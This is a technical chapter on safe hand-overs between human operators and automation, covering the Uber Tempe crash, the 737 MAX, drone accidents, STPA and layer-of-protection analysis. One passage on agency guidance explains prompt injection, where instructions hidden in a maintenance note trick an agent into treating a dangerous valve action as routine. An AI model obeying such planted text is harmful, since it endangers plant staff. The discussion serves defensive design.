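A simulation follows one possible future, whereas reachability analysis covers every disturbance within given limits. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, use it to check commands to robots before anyone plans a route:

1. A language model translates the operator's command into *signal temporal logic*, which adds measurements and time limits to temporal logic, as in "within 30 minutes, reach the first stop".
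2. A filter splits the formula into simpler parts.
3. For each part, the filter works backwards, like the parking controller from KTH, to find the *backward reachable tube*, the states from which the robot can still satisfy that part.
4. If the robot's present state is in every tube, an optimiser plans the route. Otherwise the filter passes the impossible parts to the language model, which explains the problem to the operator.

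In the first test, a driverless school bus sets off at 8:30 and has to visit three stops within 30 minutes. One stop lies in a corner of the map, enclosed by an obstacle and a school zone that is closed until 9:00, so the bus can't reach it in time. ChatGPT-4o rated the mission feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 rated it potentially feasible. The filter rejected all three versions. Today's language models are much stronger and might well detect the problem, but the filter doesn't depend on that.

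The filter depends on a correct translation, and the printed formulas contain mistakes that it isn't designed to catch. The bus could visit the stops in any order, but Llama 4's formula requires a fixed order. ChatGPT-4o's formula closes a construction zone for the first 13 minutes, although the work starts the next day. If the enclosed stop had been reachable, both formulas would probably have passed the filter, and the bus would have followed rules nobody had given it. People make such mistakes too. In a later test, the researchers wrote the formula by hand. Their text allows the robot into one area after it reaches the first goal, but their formula allows it in only after the second.

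Splitting the formula can also make the filter too strict. One of the splitting rules turns "not A until B" into "never A, and eventually B". For a boiler, "don't light the burner until you have purged the furnace" would become "never light the burner, and eventually purge the furnace", so the filter would reject every start-up. Choi and colleagues describe this rule as conservative, and the filter can run without it. A control room would have to leave it out, because so many plant procedures depend on the order of their steps.

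The opposite error is also possible. Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that each part may be feasible alone when the whole is not. Suppose a boiler's water level is at 60 per cent and falls by 4 points a minute without fresh water. It is possible to keep the level above 40 per cent or to keep the feed valve shut for ten minutes, but not both, because with the valve shut the level reaches 40 per cent after five minutes. The optimiser should detect this conflict when it finds no plan. However, its printed equations leave out disturbances, so a plan that barely works in the model could fail in practice.

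The method's slowness would limit its use in an upset. For a 30-second drone flight, splitting the formula cut the planning time from 286 seconds to 41, which is still longer than the flight. The filter explained one failure well. When the researchers required the drone to be in two distant places at once, the filter identified the impossible part, and the language model suggested visiting the places separately. The tests didn't measure whether such explanations help operators.

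### What cybersecurity agencies recommend

CISA and its partners wrote in their December 2025 guidance that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. Interlocks should therefore stay independent of the language model. For other uses, the agencies distinguish *passive* AI, whose recommendations go through the plant's usual procedure for approving changes, from *active* AI, which influences control directly. They advise limiting active control that has no human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

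The agencies also recommend sending data out of the plant's network to the model without giving the model a permanent connection back. Operators should learn to check the model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. If the model's performance falls below a set threshold, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual operation.

Staff may not be able to sustain manual operation for long, however. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. CISA warns in its guidance that relying on AI can further erode the skills needed. A plant that names manual operation as its fallback should therefore test how long its staff can keep it up.

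Later guidance covers AI agents in general. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, suggests considering simpler, lower-risk solutions for repetitive tasks. CyberScoop reports that it also requires a person to approve high-impact actions, and that the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. An agent that classified its own actions could be tricked into treating a dangerous one as routine through *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as a maintenance note. A feasibility filter wouldn't necessarily block that action, since opening the wrong valve is usually feasible.

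*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 US agencies added ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents. The December 2025 recommendations are also voluntary.

### Advice that ignores the operator's condition

None of the grid agents described here measures whether the operator is tired or overloaded. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* found the same gap in factories. Its core pool of 39 papers includes no validated system that measures workers' condition, adapts their tasks to it and lets them respond to the changes. The survey covers only openly published research, so companies may be using such systems privately.

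Researchers have built systems that predict fatigue and systems that reassign straining tasks, but separately. One network of wearable sensors predicted physical fatigue in 43 factory workers, but its dashboard gave no instructions, and its accuracy dropped for groups unlike those in the training data. Another system used recorded video to identify straining tasks and assigned them to robots, which reduced physical strain by 13 per cent, but it couldn't respond to how tired a worker was on a given day. The survey attributes this separation partly to researchers working in different fields and partly to the difficulty of getting access to real factories.

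In control rooms, mental workload matters more than physical fatigue and is harder to measure. The survey cites a 2025 review that found no reliable method for assessing it across workplaces. Until there is one, designers can use the alarm rate as a crude substitute. Software could show only urgent recommendations when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes. That rule needs no sensors on the operator, but it would not detect an operator who is exhausted on a quiet night.

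## Handling errors while the system runs

An operator in a control room can see the instruments and has interlocks as a last defence. But a drone pilot may lose the link to the aircraft, and the driver of an automated car may be looking at a phone. In such cases, the protocol has to detect the error and respond with whatever still works.

| Error | How to detect it | Possible response | What no known method resolves |
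|---|---|---|---|
| Operator gives a wrong command | check it against the plant's limits and current phase | reject it or request confirmation | a command can be permissible and still not be what the operator meant |
| Operator answers late | time stamps on requests and answers | discard the answer and send a new request | how long an answer stays valid when the situation keeps changing |
| Operator does not answer | a timer, or a camera on the operator | sound an alert, then go to the fallback state | silence can mean agreement, hesitation or unconsciousness |
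| Operator misreads the mode | commands that make no sense in the current mode | show the mode and have the operator confirm it | software cannot observe what the operator believes |
| Machine acts on a faulty sensor | compare it with other sensors and with physics | switch off the affected function and tell the operator why | several sensors can be wrong in the same way |
| Link is lost or delayed | regular signals with time stamps | follow a stored plan | neither side can be certain what the other has received |

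### Wrong, late and missing commands

A safety filter can block a command that leads straight to danger, but simple design faults make some wrong commands easy to give by accident. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, reviewed accidents with US military drones for the Federal Aviation Administration. One Predator pilot accidentally started a program that erased the drone's onboard memory in flight. A key sequence for the Predator's lights was also almost the same as the one that cut off its engine. Designers can lock such commands during flight or require a separate switch for them. These measures don't help when an operator misunderstands the situation and deliberately gives a command that seems reasonable.

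A late command can be dangerous even if it was right when the operator gave it. After a Shadow drone crashed on landing, its crew sent a command to stop the engine. The crash had damaged the antenna, so the command never arrived, and the ground station held it. When the crew took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, the station sent it the held command, and the second drone crashed too. Williams attributes the second crash to skipped checklist steps and a display that didn't show the pending command. An address and an expiry time on the command would also have prevented the second crash.

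The protocol has to specify how the system interprets receiving no command. In the next accident, the software treated the lack of a command differently depending on how urgent the situation was.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

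| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | has not detected anyone | looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; never predicts that she will cross the car's path | still looking down |
| 1.5 | detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | still looking down |
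| 1.2 | predicts a collision and suppresses its own braking | looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | looking at the road |
| 0.02 | disengages | starts to steer |

The software handled an expected hand-over, such as the end of the mapped route, sensibly. It alerted the operator in advance, and if she didn't respond, it alerted her again and gradually slowed the car. In an emergency, defined as a situation that needed very hard or sudden braking, it held back its own braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this pause to avoid violent braking for false alarms. The software didn't alert the operator during the pause, although that was when the design relied on her most. If the limited braking it allowed could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded the alert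 and slowed the car only gradually.

Removing the pause would not have prevented the collision. When the software predicted it, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian and travelling at 43 mph (19 m/s). Braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But the software also limited how fast the braking could build up, so the car would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

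The better opportunity to intervene came earlier, while the software kept changing its classification of the object. With each change, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it couldn't work out that the object was moving across the road. The repeated changes were also evidence that the software couldn't identify what was ahead. A protocol that slowed the car and alerted the operator after the first few changes would have acted more than two seconds before the collision warning. It would also have raised more false alarms, the number depending on how often the classification changed in ordinary traffic.

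The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars, for rarely reviewing recordings of its operators, and for switching off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

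### Misreading the mode

*Mode confusion* occurs when the operator believes the machine is in one mode but it is in another, so an action that would be right in the first mode has an unexpected effect. One example involves the Hunter, a US Army drone that one pilot flies by sight during take-off and another then flies from a ground station. During maintenance, a crewman switched off the autopilot and forgot to switch it back on. The take-off pilot, who didn't use the autopilot, did not notice. The second pilot assumed it was on, did not notice that the drone was descending, and could not recover it.

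The Predator's display made this kind of error likely. According to Williams, the pilot's main display didn't show whether the autopilot was on, and moving the flight controls had no effect while it was. To switch it off, the pilot had to work through four menus, which took about 7 seconds on average. The drone travels about 250 m in that time at its cruising speed of 70 knots.

Operators can also misunderstand what a mode does. FlightGlobal's *USAF pins RQ-4B loss on crew error, control logic ignorance* reports that the crew of a Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, misunderstood its control logic. The drone overshot the runway and crashed in a field. CHIRP's *USAF RQ-4B Accident Report* dates the accident to 6 August 2021 and values the aircraft at about $64 million.

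Formal methods can find some of these traps before anyone flies. In 2002 the computer scientist John Rushby used a model checker to compare the autopilot of an MD-88 airliner with a simple model of what its pilots expect. It found a sequence of actions after which the aircraft would keep climbing when the pilots expected it to level off at a chosen altitude. The method finds only mismatches with the expectations in the model, and a tired or poorly trained pilot may have different expectations.

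### The Global Hawk that taxied too fast

On 6 December 1999, a Global Hawk landed safely at Edwards Air Force Base in California and then ran off the runway while taxiing. These drones follow a preprogrammed plan for the whole mission, including taxiing. *Innovative Development*, a RAND study of the programme, explains that a temperature problem in the electronics bay had cut the mission short and put the drone into a contingency mode. Because of other air traffic, the drone had to use a secondary contingency plan whose taxi commands nobody had validated.

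Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, traces the error to a rule in the planning software. Whenever two consecutive waypoints differed in altitude by more than a certain amount, the software set the speed between them to 155 knots (287 km/h). This was the drone's descent speed, and the programmers hadn't expected two waypoints on the ground to differ by that much. The crew didn't know the plan contained this speed. When they commanded the drone to taxi, it accelerated until it was going too fast to make a turn, and its nose gear collapsed.

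Feng and colleagues write that the operator commanded a speed of 6 knots and the drone reached 155. Williams mentions no command of 6 knots and gives 155 only as the planned speed. In his 2004 review he also blames a "software bug", while in his 2006 report he says the software performed as designed. The two descriptions are compatible because the software correctly followed a rule that was wrong for taxiing.

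The dangerous speed was already in the plan, so a better model of the crew would have changed little, although Feng and colleagues use the accident to argue for including the operator in synthesis. A requirement such as "always, if the drone is taxiing, its speed is below 20 knots" would have caught the error. A display of the next planned speed, which Williams recommends, might also have caught it. The planners were also overworked. Writing and validating one plan took three to five weeks, and they were working on five or more missions at a time. Members of the test squadron said afterwards that they had expected planning to break down.

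### Faulty sensors and the Boeing 737 MAX

Comparing sensors is the usual way to detect a fault. If two disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With three, the software can follow the two that agree. In 2017 the crew of a Global Hawk switched off two of its four navigation units after take-off, which was standard procedure. One of the remaining two then began producing bad data. The drone did not detect the fault, rolled until it was nearly upside down, and broke up in a dive, according to Air Force Times' *Faulty nav data caused drone to enter fatal dive, break apart* (2018).

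Software can also check whether a reading is physically plausible. A Fire Scout, a Navy drone helicopter, was hovering at 500 feet when its altimeter wrongly read 2 feet. When it was commanded to land, it descended 2 feet. The software then registered a landing and shut down the engine, and the helicopter fell. If the reading had jumped, comparing it with the altitude a few moments earlier might have revealed the fault.

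On the 737 MAX, pilots had to rescue the aircraft from a sensor fault that also affected their own instruments. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure this angle. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that this sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, and 59 degrees higher on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. MCAS pushed the nose down on both flights, and all 346 people on board died.

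Boeing had tested in a simulator whether pilots could handle unintended nose-down movements. It moved the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause this. On the real flights, the same fault also set off a shaking control column and warnings that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots, who had to diagnose several symptoms at once, took longer.

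A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the evening before, with the same fault. They stopped MCAS with two cutout switches and continued to their destination. KNKT, the Indonesian transport safety committee, found that this crew reported several malfunctions after landing, but not the shaking column or their use of the switches. The flight manual and the pilots' training did not mention MCAS either. The next crew therefore had to diagnose the fault without the most useful information about it.

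A designer can reduce this risk by using two or more sensors, switching the function off when they disagree, and telling the operator what is off and why. Running the check while stopping is still safe also helps. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an MQ-9 drone whose angle gauge showed about 7 degrees on the ground instead of −1. The crew missed the error, and the warnings appeared only when the drone had reached liftoff speed.

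### Lost and delayed links

A machine can detect a lost link by checking for a signal sent at regular intervals. Suppose a drone is sent one every 0.1 seconds, and 1 per cent are lost at random. If it declares the link lost after three missing signals in a row, it raises a false alarm about once every 28 hours. If it waits for five, it raises one about every 32 years, and detection takes only 0.2 seconds longer. Real losses often come in bursts, for instance when a banking aircraft blocks its own antenna, so designers need to measure how long these gaps last.

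After losing the link, a drone usually follows a stored plan, such as climbing, circling or flying home. The plan has to suit the drone's current situation, and the accident at Edwards showed that this is hard to ensure for every contingency.

A working link can carry a command from the wrong sender. In March 1999, staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada tested a radio code that orders an aircraft to destroy itself. They didn't know that a Global Hawk was flying over the neighbouring test range. The drone was high enough to receive the signal and destroyed itself, at a loss of about $45 million. *Innovative Development* notes that there was no human in the loop who could have disregarded the command. Encrypted authentication can block commands from unknown senders, but it can't prevent mistakes by authorised ones.

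When one ground station hands an aircraft to another over an unreliable link, no protocol can make both operators certain that they agree on who has control. Suppose operator A sends "you have control", and operator B confirms. B can't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A would have to confirm that too, and so on, and the last message may always be lost. A practical remedy is to give authority an expiry time. For example, A's authority could end at noon, and B's could begin one second later if B has accepted it. This prevents both operators from having authority at once, but a lost message may leave the aircraft without an operator for a while, so it needs a fallback state for that period.

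### Fallback states and where none is safe

A useful fallback state must be one that the machine can reach without the operator from every state in which an error can occur, and in which the plant can stay until help arrives. Stopping at the roadside often meets both conditions for a car, although many cars stopping at once can block a city, as in the San Francisco power cut. Some plants have no state in which they can wait for help.

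| Response | Aircraft in flight | Running chemical reaction | Patient who needs insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | not possible before landing | closing the feed does not stop what is already reacting | glucose rises, and within hours the blood can become dangerously acidic |
| Hold | circle until fuel runs low | keep the temperature steady while the cooling works | continue the usual background dose, which may be wrong after a meal or exercise |
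| Degrade in steps | simpler autopilot, then the nearest suitable airfield | slower feed, then full cooling, then a chemical that stops the reaction | no automatic corrections, then a preset background dose, then injections |
| Hand to a second operator | another ground station | a colleague in the control room | a relative or nurse who is nearby |

The reaction shows how quickly a holding state can fail. As a rule of thumb, many reactions run twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming. If the cooling fails and the temperature at first rises by r degrees a minute, it runs out of control after about

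t = 10 / (r × ln 2)

minutes, provided that the vessel still contains enough material to react. For r = 1, this is 14 minutes. After ten minutes, the temperature has risen by only 17 °C, but barely four minutes remain. An operator who judges the time left from the average rise so far will act too late.

Degrading in steps is usually the best choice for such plants because it keeps the essential function running and gives someone time to help. However, each step needs its own analysis, and people have to know how to operate the plant at that step. A Global Hawk lost in June 2018 had no suitable step left. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, three airfields in Portugal could have taken it, but a crew can select an airfield in flight only if the planners have already entered it in the mission plan. Otherwise, someone has to land the drone manually, which its pilots do not learn to do.

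A second operator helps most if the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. If each misses 10 per cent of hazards and their misses are independent, both miss 1 per cent of hazards. If half of each operator's misses have a shared cause, such as a misleading display, both miss about 5 per cent.

Handing over to the second operator can also cause an accident. Williams found problems with such transfers in almost every drone system. One Predator crashed after its crew did the checklist steps in the wrong order, which switched off the engine and the software that kept the aircraft stable. On an Altair drone, one of two side-by-side control consoles failed during a test, and the aircraft went into its lost-link mode while the crew switched to the other. The second console came online with its fuel switch in the wrong position, which stopped the engine, but the pilot restarted it. Williams suggests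 software that sets the receiving console to match the sending one before the transfer. If the sending console has failed, the software would have to use the last known good settings.

### Returning control to the machine

The 2014 hand-over method of Li and colleagues only sketches how control goes back to the machine. Its proof covers a controller that starts in a permitted state and runs while its assumptions hold. By the time an operator wants to return control, an assumption has failed, and the operator may have taken the plant into a state that the controller would never have entered. A safe return therefore requires that

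- the controller can still meet its specification from the plant's present state,
- its memory reflects what happened while the operator was in control,
- the cause of the hand-over has gone,
- the machine's first command roughly matches the operator's last one, so that the plant doesn't jump,
- the next hazard is far enough away that the operator would have time to respond to another request, and
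- the operator has deliberately given up control and knows what to watch for.

The toy tank shows why the machine needs memory. The machine keeps the level between 1 and 3 if the outlet is never open two minutes in a row. Suppose someone has been working the supply valve by hand and wants to return it to the machine at level 1. If the outlet was open in the last minute, it will now stay shut for a minute, and the machine can refill the tank to 2. If the outlet was shut, it may open now, and if it does, the tank will run dry whatever the machine does. The level is the same in both cases, so checking it alone isn't enough to determine whether the machine should accept control.

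Uber's test car checked some of these conditions. To engage the software, the operator had to pull up a knob and press a button, and the car had to be on a mapped route. This prevented an accidental return, but it didn't test whether the operator was ready to supervise. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software disengaged with an alert. The operator took control three seconds later, logged the event, and re-engaged the software after ten more seconds.

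#### Swinging back and forth

If a machine requests help when a measurement falls below a limit and takes control back as soon as the measurement rises above the same limit, noise can switch control back and forth. For example, a car might hand over when its camera can see less than 50 m of lane, so patchy fog that varies the view between 45 and 55 m would trigger repeated transfers. Separate limits, such as 50 m for requesting help and 80 m for taking control back, prevent this.

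Each transfer can also disturb the plant before the disturbance from the last one has faded. Suppose a switch multiplies the plant's deviation from its target by at most μ, and the deviation then shrinks as e^(−λt). If the time between switches is at least τ, the deviation shrinks overall when μ × e^(−λτ) < 1, which means

τ > ln μ / λ.

If the operator steadies the plant as reliably as the machine does, then with μ = 2 and λ = 0.1 per second, control has to stay with one of them for at least 7 seconds before switching. A protocol also has to allow exceptions, such as when a driver faints and the machine has to take over immediately.

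A waiting time alone is not enough, as the 737 MAX showed. The pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with a switch on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS acted again five seconds after they let go. On the Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor kept showing a steep angle, and the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each push, but did not fully counter the last few. According to KNKT, the first ten-second push moved the trim, which sets the angle of the tail, from 6.1 to 3.8 units, and the captain's first correction brought it back only to 4.7. Even small shortfalls add up, so a pilot who restores all but 0.2 units each time has lost 4 units after 20 pushes.

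On both aircraft, the fault returned when the automation was switched back on. During the earlier Lion Air flight, the captain moved the cutout switches back to normal, the problem reappeared almost at once, and he cut the system out again. On the Ethiopian flight, the crew had also cut the system out, but the flight data suggest that it was back on about 32 seconds before impact. The pilots made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

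After an override, the machine should stay off until the operator re-engages it and a check shows that the cause has gone. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Other systems would also benefit from a limit on how many times the machine can take back control. After a second failed return, for instance, the machine could stay in a degraded mode until someone has inspected it. The difficult case is an operator who can't cope without the machine, because it is then dangerous either to leave the operator in control or to return control to the machine.

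### Detecting use that departs from what was certified

All these responses depend on people using the system roughly as its designers expected. Regulators certify a system for a particular kind of use, and the tests and proofs may not apply to other uses. Some departures from the expected use are easy to detect. Uber's camera had recorded the operator repeatedly looking away, and after the crash the company began monitoring its operators' attention in real time.

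In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) address deviations that a camera can't show. They propose learning a model of normal operation from past data, using statistics and expert knowledge to set a threshold, and raising an alert when the running system deviates from the model by more than that threshold. In their example, a user forgets to announce a meal to an insulin pump, so the pump delivers its small automatic doses but no dose for the meal.

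The data came from a clinical study in which patients ate snacks without taking a meal dose. Only 5 of the 12 patients who completed it had enough usable snacks, between 7 and 18 each. The researchers took the glucose and insulin readings from 30 minutes before each snack to two hours after it, and compared them with those from the next two and a half hours. They turned the relationship between the two signals into greyscale images and trained a separate neural network for each patient to distinguish the two periods.

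The networks classified between 60 and 69 per cent of the images correctly, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Their F1 scores, which reflect both missed meals and false alarms, were between 0.58 and 0.65. These results are far from good enough for an alarm, though Ngabonziza and colleagues call them promising. If the software checked six periods a day, one of which contained an unannounced meal, and was right 64 per cent of the time, it would miss more than a third of these meals and raise almost two false alarms a day. Only about one alarm in four would be correct.

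Performance in real use could be worse than reported. The researchers made 26 to 30 images from each snack, and they don't report keeping each snack's images together in either the training or the test data. If the two sets shared snacks, the networks may have done better than they would on new ones. The comparison periods also always began two hours after a snack, so a network could learn to distinguish the early effects of a snack from the late ones without learning what a day without snacks looks like. Because the images include data from two hours after the snack, an alarm based on them would come too late to prevent most of the rise in glucose.

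Even a perfect detector would not settle how the pump should respond. Ngabonziza and colleagues point out that a fault in the pump or its controller can produce the same pattern as a forgotten announcement. If the patient forgot, a careful extra dose may help. If a blocked tube is stopping the insulin from reaching the patient, commanding more does nothing, and the patient needs an injection. The pump can alert the patient and suggest checking the tube, but at night the patient may sleep through the alert.

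## Testing the system and showing that it is safe

A detector for forgotten meals can find a problem only once patients are wearing the pump, so designers need other evidence before a system goes into use. They must look for ways a hand-over can cause harm, check that the protocol stays safe when the operator makes ordinary slips, and measure how often real people fail. They must also work out whether the operator and the automatic safeguards together make accidents rare enough. A synthesised protocol needs the same evidence, because its proof holds only for the model.

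### Hazard analysis that includes the operator

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding hazards that can arise even when every component works as designed. Engineers using it look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether a person or a computer gives them, while with older methods they mostly look for parts that might break. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects.

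Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the work into four steps. For a Level 3 car that hands control to its driver on a motorway, they could look like this:

1. *Define the purpose of the analysis.* The engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Thomas's losses for a car include death or injury, damage to property, failure to complete the journey and a dissatisfied customer. The main hazard in a hand-over is a moving car that nobody controls.
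2. *Model the control structure.* The engineers draw who commands what, and what feedback each controller receives. The company's managers are at the top, followed by the driver, the software and the car itself. The driver can command the software through a button, or the car directly through the wheel and pedals. The software observes the driver through a camera and a grip sensor.
3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* For each command, the engineers consider four possibilities: nobody gives it, someone gives it when they shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.
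4. *Identify loss scenarios.* The engineers work out how each unsafe action could come about. For example, the camera might classify a sleeping driver in sunglasses as attentive.

The table applies the third step to one command, the car's release of the steering to the driver.

| How the release can be unsafe | Example | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen | the driver swerves round debris that the cameras missed, and the car steers back | a firm turn of the wheel ends automatic steering |
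| It happens when it should not | the driver is asleep | the car checks the driver before it lets go |
| Wrong time or order | the car lets go at the moment it issues the request | the car keeps driving until the driver is ready |
| Too short or too long | the steering force disappears abruptly in a bend | the car reduces the force gradually and restores it if the car drifts |

Even this short table contains a conflict. A sleeping driver who slumps against the wheel also turns it firmly, so the car has to distinguish a slump from a deliberate swerve. Because neither the steering nor the driver camera is faulty, analysing each part alone could easily miss the problem.

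The fallback needs the same analysis. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its software had misclassified the situation and began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Because pulling over is a sensible response to most problems, an engineer might forget to check when it is dangerous.

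The fourth step often leads to missing feedback. A tutorial from IPA, Japan's information technology promotion agency, gives the example of China Airlines flight 006. The autopilot compensated for an engine malfunction until it reached its limits, without notifying the pilots. They noticed a slight turn and switched the autopilot off to fly by hand, and the aircraft went into a dive. A display of how far the autopilot was moving the controls could have let the pilots match its settings before they took over, as the water tank's operator does in the balance position.

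STPA produces requirements but no probabilities, and it doesn't guarantee that engineers will find every scenario. It can also produce more results than a team can handle. A guide from the Finnish research centre VTT (2023) therefore adds a score for ranking the results, and an optional extension on interactions between people and machines.

### Model checking with human errors

Some of these requirements are precise enough for a computer to check. Abdulkhaleq developed an algorithm that translates unsafe scenarios from STPA into temporal logic, which engineers can use to verify the software. Matthew Bolton, Ellen Bass and Radu Siminiceanu added the operator's mistakes to the model being checked in *Generating Phenotypical Erroneous Human Behavior to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction Using Model Checking* (2012).

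In the method of Bolton and colleagues, an analyst first describes the correct way to do a task as a hierarchy of activities, with conditions for starting, repeating and finishing each one. Software then adds possible errors, so that the modelled operator can skip an action, repeat one, jump to a different step or do something that doesn't belong to the task. The analyst sets the maximum number of erroneous acts, and the model checker searches every combination up to that number for one that violates a safety requirement. In a model of a radiation therapy machine, it found a dangerous outcome that a single kind of slip could cause, and Bolton and colleagues then changed the design to prevent it.

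In a hand-over, the driver's task might be to look at the road, grip the wheel and press a button to accept control. The requirement is that the car never gives up control unless the driver has done the first two. If the car responds to the button alone, the checker finds a violation with one driver error, since the driver can press the button without gripping the wheel. If the car also waits for the camera and the grip sensor to confirm the first two steps, it keeps control however many steps the driver skips, so the requirement holds. This design depends on the sensors, so the next check has to include a camera that is wrong about where the driver is looking.

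The number of possible error combinations grows quickly. If a task has six actions and each can go wrong in six ways, there are 36 ways to make one mistake, 540 to make two and 4,320 to make three. A model checker can handle far more cases than that, but it must also check each combination against every state of the machine. Analysts therefore keep the limit on the number of errors low, and a design that passes with one error may fail with two.

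The result also doesn't depend on how likely an error is. This helps when nobody has reliable data on error rates, because a slip that can kill someone is worth removing even if it is rare. But when a design can't rule out every error, someone still has to estimate how often the remaining ones will happen.

### How much credit an operator can earn

Process plants do this with layer-of-protection analysis. It starts with how often an upset occurs and multiplies that by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose an upset happens once in ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and an interlock fails one time in a hundred. The expected number of accidents per year is

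0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Now suppose the alarm and the interlock share a sensor that fails one time in a hundred. When it fails, the operator gets no alarm and the interlock does not act. The figure becomes

0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.0011,

about eleven times as high. Training the operator would hardly help. Even if the operator missed only one alarm in a hundred, the figure would still be 0.0010, because nobody can respond to an alarm that never sounds. A second sensor would bring it back to about 0.0001.

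The operator's one-in-ten chance of failure is also the lowest that can usually be claimed. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, allows the plant's ordinary control system to reduce risk by a factor of no more than ten, and most alarms come from that system. EEMUA's alarm guide allows a claim between one in ten and one in a hundred only if the alarm system meets the stricter requirements for safety equipment, and allows no claim below one in a hundred for any operator action. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety in the US, uses one in ten for a simple, well-documented action with a clear indication and ten minutes to respond. The boiler operator had five minutes before the interlock acted, so would not qualify for that figure.

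A limit of one in ten does not show that a particular operator achieves it. An upset that triggers an alarm flood affects the operator's performance just when a correct response is needed. If the operator misses half the alarms under those conditions, the original estimate rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005. If the operator's own mistake caused the upset, the misunderstanding behind it may also prevent a correct response, so an analyst should not count that operator as an independent safeguard.

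### What a trial can show

To find out how often people really fail, designers have to watch them, usually in a simulator first. Suppose 300 hand-overs all succeed. If the true failure rate were p, and each hand-over were independent of the others, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If hand-overs fail independently with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 hand-overs is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.00994. A trial of 300 hand-overs without a failure therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 1 per cent of hand-overs fail. In general, n hand-overs without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate at this confidence level. If one hand-over fails, the trial needs about 474 hand-overs in total to support the same 1 per cent limit.

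| Failure rate to rule out | Hand-overs needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

A failure rate of 1 per cent of hand-overs would be far too high for a car without a fallback, because a driver with one hand-over a week would have a failure about every two years. At five hand-overs an hour in a simulator, ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 6,000 hours of driving.

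Like the wheelchair commands, hand-overs by the same person are not independent. Suppose the 300 hand-overs come from 30 drivers with ten each. If failure depends mainly on the person, for example because some people never understand the request, the trial in effect contains 30 observations rather than 300. It can then show only that no more than about 10 per cent of drivers have such a problem.

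An average can also hide failures in rare conditions. If heavy rain accounts for 1 per cent of hand-overs, a random sample of 300 contains about three in heavy rain. Three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent in those conditions. The designer can simulate many more hand-overs in heavy rain, but can only simulate dangers that somebody has thought of, perhaps with the help of STPA.

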